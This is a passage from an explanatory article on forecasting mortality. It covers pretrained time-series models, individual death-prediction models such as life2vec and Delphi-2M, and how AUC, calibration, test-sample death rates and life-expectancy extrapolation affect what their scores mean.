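The mortality test used older versions of Chronos and TimesFM. Newer pretrained models include TimesFM-3, which *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) evaluates, as well as Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai 2.0. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) found that the last three made particularly strong improvements over simple baselines on records of business processes. TimesFM's poor results on mortality may therefore be a weak guide to how its current version would perform. There appears to be no published test of any of these newer models on national death rates.

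Better scores on other data would not guarantee better forecasts for pensions. *Foundation or Formula?* cites a 2026 study by Adler and colleagues in which the probabilities from five pretrained models became less reliable as the forecasts grew longer. Chronos's mortality forecasts also lost accuracy quickly as the horizon grew from five to 20 years, so the new models most need testing at long horizons.

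Larger training datasets make it harder to test a model fairly. TimesFM-2.0 was trained on Google search trends, Wikipedia page views, weather and electricity use, according to *Foundation vs. Specialized Models* (2025). The Human Mortality Database is free to download, so a future training dataset could easily include it. A backtest would then partly measure how well the model had memorized the outcomes. *Foundation or Formula?* uses simulated series instead of public data, but simulated deaths cannot show how well a model forecasts real ones. The safest test is to publish forecasts now and score them against death rates from years after the model's release.

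## Predicting individual deaths with the life table as a baseline

Life tables and forecasts of national death rates both assign the same risk to everyone of the same age, sex and country. In the 2023 Social Security table, every American man of 65 has a 1.6 percent chance of dying within the year, whether he is healthy or has lung cancer. Some researchers train models on personal records, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and incomes, to distinguish the risks of people within such a group. The life table is the natural baseline for these models because it shows how well age and sex alone predict death.

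### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher risks to the people who die sooner. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match observed death rates. A model can have either without the other, as shown by an example with ten people of the same age and sex, two of whom die during the period.

| Person | Outcome | Life table | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
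| 1 | Died | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | Survived | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | Died | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| 4 | Survived | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 to 8 | Survived | 20% each | 10% each | 5% each |
| 9 and 10 | Survived | 20% each | 5% each | 2.5% each |
| Expected deaths | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| AUC | | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Each person who died is paired with each person who survived, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the person who died had the higher predicted risk, with ties counting as half. Here there are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. Model A ranks 15 correctly and its only error is placing person 2 above person 3, so its AUC is 15/16, or 0.94. The life table gives both people in every pair the same risk, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. A related measure, the C-index, also takes into account the order in which people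 die.

The life table and model A both correctly predict two deaths. Model B ranks people exactly as model A does but halves every risk, so an insurer who relied on it would expect only one. With thousands of people, researchers can check calibration in more detail. For example, if a model is well calibrated, about 10 percent of the people with a predicted risk of about 10 percent will die.

### How much of the score comes from age

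The life table scored 0.5 only because all ten people were the same age. Suppose five are 40 and five are 85, and both deaths are among the 85-year-olds. Each person who died then ranks above the five 40-year-olds and ties with the three surviving 85-year-olds, which gives an AUC of 6.5/8, or 0.81. The table's score now looks good even though it still can't separate people of the same age.

In real populations, age and sex alone can give a high AUC. *Deep learning-based prediction of one-year mortality in Finland* (Vabalas, Hartonen and colleagues, 2024) used medical and socioeconomic records for 5.4 million people, some going back 50 years. A recurrent neural network was trained on deaths in 2018 and tested on different people in 2020. It had an AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.897 for age and sex alone.

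Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.934 using the same records reduced to yes-or-no variables. It therefore achieved almost four-fifths of the gain over age and sex without deep learning.

Comparing people of the same age and sex shows more clearly what the records add. The baseline then falls to 0.5, while the network still scores 0.77 for men and 0.82 for women up to age 60. Its performance within age groups declines at older ages, when most deaths occur. Vabalas and colleagues suggest that older people differ so much in health that those about to die stand out less.

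Scores from samples with different age ranges are not comparable. In *Machine learning prediction of survival in centenarians after age 100*, the best model had an AUC of only 0.71 for deaths within a year, but everyone in the sample was about the same age. In *Construction and validation of a DNN-based biological age and its influencing factors*, which used data from a large Chinese cohort, a deep-learning estimate of "biological age" scored 0.694, only slightly above the 0.690 for ordinary age.

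### life2vec

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023), later published in *Nature Computational Science*, describes life2vec, the best-known early model of this kind. The researchers used Danish national registers to turn each person's history from 2008 to 2015 into a sequence of codes for events such as a diagnosis, a new job or a month's income. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, first to fill in hidden codes and then to predict who would die in the four years from January 2016.

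The test covered middle-aged people, though the paper gives the age range as 30 to 55 in one place and 35 to 55 in another. One of its baselines, called "life tables", is a logistic regression on age and sex fitted to the same data, not a published table. The two should rank people in much the same order.

| Model | Correlation with outcome | Balanced accuracy | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.059 | 0.555 | 0.650 |
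| Logistic regression on event counts | 0.149 | 0.639 | 0.735 |
| Simple neural network | 0.340 | 0.768 | 0.822 |
| Recurrent network | 0.369 | 0.778 | 0.834 |
| life2vec | 0.413 | 0.788 | 0.845 |

The first two measures correct for people whose outcome is unknown, mainly emigrants. Balanced accuracy averages the share of deaths and the share of survivors that a model classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. A score of 0.788 does not mean that 79 percent of the people the model predicted would die actually died. The ranking score is similar to an AUC.

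life2vec improved on age and sex by a wide margin. But the recurrent network, given the same event sequences, achieved 94 percent of the improvement in the ranking score, so the detailed records probably mattered much more than the transformer. Logistic regression was far behind the neural networks here, though it nearly matched one in Finland. How researchers prepare the data for a simple baseline evidently makes a big difference.

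Age contributed little because the age range was narrow, which makes this a demanding test of the personal data. The range also leaves out most deaths. In the Finnish data, only 13 percent of the people who died in 2020 were under 65.

life2vec found fewer of the deaths that came late in the four-year period, and it did better for people with more health records. The five deaths closest to the group it considered safest were two accidents, a heart attack, a brain cancer and a cervical cancer. Savcisens and colleagues did not test the model outside Denmark. They also trained it on roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors, so its raw probabilities are not real-world risks without an adjustment.

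According to The Youth Times' *How long you got?* (2024), news of the model led to claims of a "death calculator", and fraudulent websites offered life expectancy predictions in exchange for personal data. The real model estimated whether someone would survive four years, not the date of their death.

### Delphi-2M and newer models

In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) built Delphi-2M, a model that predicts a person's later health as well as death. They trained it on data from 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study, and validated it on another 100,639. Its inputs are past diagnoses, age, sex, body mass, smoking and drinking.

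Delphi-2M gives a yearly rate for death and for each of 1,256 diagnoses. If someone's death rate is 0.02 and the diagnosis rates add up to 0.38, the total is 0.40. The average wait for the next event is then 1/0.40 = 2.5 years, and the chance that this event is death is 0.02/0.40 = 5 percent. The program can draw an event and a waiting time at random, add them to the person's history and update the rates. Repeating this produces a possible future health history.

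Shmatko and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.97 for both sexes when death was the next event. They calculated it separately for each sex within five-year age groups, so a life table would have scored only slightly above 0.5. The gain is impressive, but many of these predictions came shortly before death, after a diagnosis that made death likely. In one example, a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer multiplied a person's predicted death rate almost ten thousandfold.

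Accuracy declines over longer periods. The average AUC across all diagnoses was 0.76 for the next event and 0.70 with a ten-year gap. In simulations of the health of more than 63,000 people from age 60, 17 percent of the simulated diagnoses were correct in the first year and fewer than 14 percent were after 20 years. Simulations based only on age and sex got 12 to 13 percent right, so little of the advantage remained after 20 years.

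They also tested the model on 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80 without retraining it. After a one-year gap, they predicted diagnoses over the following year. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in the equivalent British test. This is good evidence that the patterns carry over to a similar country, although the average covers hundreds of diagnoses and is weak evidence about death in particular.

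Newer models use other data or forecast over shorter periods. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) reports that HealthFormer predicted deaths from cardiovascular disease in UK Biobank with a C-index of 0.826. Age contributes to that figure, because the participants joined at ages from 37 to 73. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026) describes a model that simulates a hospital patient's next few weeks many times and counts how often the patient dies. The model's longest mortality forecast is 30 days.

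In *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026), demographic data alone predicted death with an AUC of 0.837. A measure of patients' existing illnesses reached 0.866, and adding a sequence model raised this to 0.880. The last gain is statistically clear but small, so knowing which illnesses a patient has appears to provide most of the predictive information in the full sequence.

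### The share of deaths in the test sample

Accuracy, the share of people a model classifies correctly, depends heavily on how many of them die. For example, a model that correctly identifies 80 percent of deaths and 80 percent of survivors might be tested on two groups of 10,000 people. Half of the first group die, compared with 1 percent of the second, which is about the yearly share in Finland.

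| | Half die | 1% die |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 5,000 | 100 |
| Deaths the model predicts | 4,000 | 80 |
| Survivors it wrongly expects to die | 1,000 | 1,980 |
| Accuracy of the model | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of predicting that nobody dies | 50% | 99% |
| Share who die among those it expects to die | 80% | 4% |

The model looks useful in the first group. In the second, it is far less accurate than a forecast that nobody will die, and 96 percent of the people predicted to die survive. The AUC would be the same in both groups, so it cannot be used to detect this problem.

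Accuracy can also be misleading in real benchmarks. *PyHealth 2.0* (2026) reports results for six models on a set of hospital records. Five had an accuracy of 89.67 percent without correctly identifying a single death. The sixth identified some deaths but had a lower accuracy of 82.36 percent.

Researchers often balance the numbers of deaths and survivors to help a model learn, which is reasonable if they balance only the training data. *Predicting mortality in the very old*, a study of German insurance records, used training data in which half the people had died, but its test data kept the real share of survivors, about 90 percent. *The Importance of Age in the Prediction of Mortality*, based on an Irish study of aging, balanced the sample before splitting it, so about half the people in its test data had died too.

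*Curiosity-0826-4B* used test samples of 5,000 patients, each with at least 500 deaths where enough were available. If 2 percent of patients normally die, a sample with 500 deaths has five times the usual death rate. A perfectly calibrated model would then seem to predict far too few deaths unless the researchers reweighted the sample.

Average precision is useful when deaths are rare because it depends on how many of the people ranked as high risk die. In Finland, the neural network scored 0.223, almost double the age-and-sex baseline's 0.119, while guessing would score about 0.01. This gain over the baseline is much larger than the gain in AUC.

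### How predictable is a lifespan?

In *The limits of predicting individual-level longevity*, Badolato, Decter-Frain and colleagues (2026) compared 12 statistical and machine-learning models on a long-running US survey of older people. The models used more than 150 predictors, including health, habits and finances. Machine learning was about as accurate as the older statistical methods. All the models ranked people fairly well by how long they lived, but none explained most of the variation in lifespan. Myrskylä notes that the main predictors were familiar ones, such as age, diabetes and smoking.

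An earlier result from the same survey suggests the opposite. Weiss, Azhir and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICTING MORTALITY IN ADULTS USING TRANSFORMERS*, report an average precision of 0.900 for a transformer and 0.395 for conventional models. This would be an enormous improvement, but their short conference abstract omits the share of deaths in the test data, a score for age alone, and whether answers from the same person could appear in both the training and test data. Until those details are available, the broader comparison by Badolato and colleagues is more convincing.

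Predictions become much worse when everyone is the same age and the data come from early in life. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, Breen and Seltzer (2026) used 1940 census records to predict the age at death of about 121,000 American men born in 1910. The records included education, income, occupation, race and marital status. College graduates lived almost three years longer than men with only elementary schooling, but the best combination of algorithms explained just 1.3 percent of the variation in age at death.

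These findings are compatible because lifespans vary widely within each group. Suppose half a generation lives three years longer on average than the other half, and ages at death within each half have a standard deviation of 8 years. The variance between the halves is 1.5² = 2.25, and the variance within them is 8² = 64. Knowing which half someone belongs to therefore explains only 2.25/66.25, or 3.4 percent, of the variance in age at death.

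The men's later health records would surely have improved the predictions, but even recent medical data leave a lot of uncertainty. Breen and Seltzer cite a study of American Medicare patients in which even the highest-risk patients had less than a 25 percent chance of dying within a year.

### From a short-term risk to a life expectancy

A model that predicts deaths over one or four years does not give a person's life expectancy. Calculating life expectancy requires a death rate for every remaining year of life, and most of those years are far beyond the period the model was tested on.

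The next table shows how much the missing years matter when a model predicts that a 65-year-old has twice the usual risk of death. It assumes that the average 65-year-old has a yearly death rate of 0.016 and that the rate rises by about 10 percent with each year of age. The figures are years of remaining life.

| How long the extra risk lasts | Death rates stay at today's levels | Death rates fall by 1% a year |
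|---|---|---|
| No extra risk | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| One year | 16.3 | 17.2 |
| Halves every five years | 14.6 | 15.5 |
| For life | 11.8 | 12.4 |

In the last three rows, the person has almost the same chance of dying in the coming year, a little over 3 percent, but remaining life expectancy ranges from 11.8 to 17.2 years. A one-year test therefore cannot show which row is right. Delphi-2M gives some guidance, because its estimated effect of septicemia on mortality fades quickly, while the effect of some cancers takes several years to halve.

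Choosing a column of the life table means forecasting mortality for the whole population. A researcher can take this forecast from a projected life table, with projected death rates filling in the future years of the person's birth cohort, or directly assume how fast death rates will fall. A model trained on past records assumes no decline if it applies the old death rates to future years.

Delphi-2M can't supply all these rates. UK Biobank has little follow-up after age 80, and Shmatko and colleagues warn that the model is unreliable beyond that age, so they end their simulations there. A 65-year-old American man lives another 18 years on average, to about 83. To estimate his life expectancy, a researcher would have to add death rates for older ages from another source, most obviously a life table.

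Even a correct life expectancy would predict one person's date of death poorly. At today's death rates, 24 percent of people die before 75 and 17 percent live past 90 (first row of the table).

### Individual risks and the population average

The expected number of deaths in a population is the sum of its members' risks of dying. In the ten-person example, Model A distributed the risk much better than the life table, but both predicted two deaths. Better discrimination therefore doesn't necessarily improve a forecast of average mortality.

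Delphi-2M ranks people's risk of death very well, but its estimates of mortality are below national rates. It was trained on data from UK Biobank volunteers, who are wealthier and better educated than the general population. They were also all alive when they joined, so the data contain no deaths before that point. An insurer who added up Delphi-2M's predicted risks for the whole country would expect too few deaths.

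The Finnish network had an AUC of 0.956 for deaths from COVID-19, although its training data contained none. It could identify the people most likely to die if they caught the disease, because many were already old or ill. But no model could have predicted the pandemic or its death toll from the records up to September 2019.

Personal data can improve a forecast of the average death rate when they show that the population is changing. Smoking is the best example. Suppose that smokers die at twice the rate of other people, and that the share of smokers among 65-year-olds falls from 40 to 20 percent over 20 years. Even if neither group's death rate changes, the average falls from 1.4 to 1.2 times the rate for nonsmokers, a decline of 14 percent, or about 0.8 percent a year. That is about as fast as the entire long-run decline the US Social Security trustees assume.

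A Lee–Carter model fitted to years when the share of smokers was steady would miss this decline. If it were fitted to the 20 years of falling smoking instead, it would continue the decline after the share had leveled off. A forecaster with smoking histories could avoid both errors, because many habits of the people who will be 65 in 2046 are already known. Myrskylä cites Li and Raftery's 2021 forecasts of smoking-related mortality in the United States, and lists obesity and alcohol as other causes forecasters could use.

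Medical records could show similar changes, such as a generation that develops diabetes earlier than its parents did. Shmatko and colleagues suggest adding up individual predictions to project the burden of disease over the next 10 to 20 years. Researchers would first have to match the predicted death rates to national ones, and then separate real changes in health from changes in record-keeping. The second step is difficult. Delphi-2M predicts diseases found only in hospital records at about ten times the usual rate for people who already have another hospital record, partly because other participants' hospital data are missing. If doctors began testing more people for diabetes, a model could likewise treat the additional diagnoses as worsening health and wrongly forecast higher mortality.
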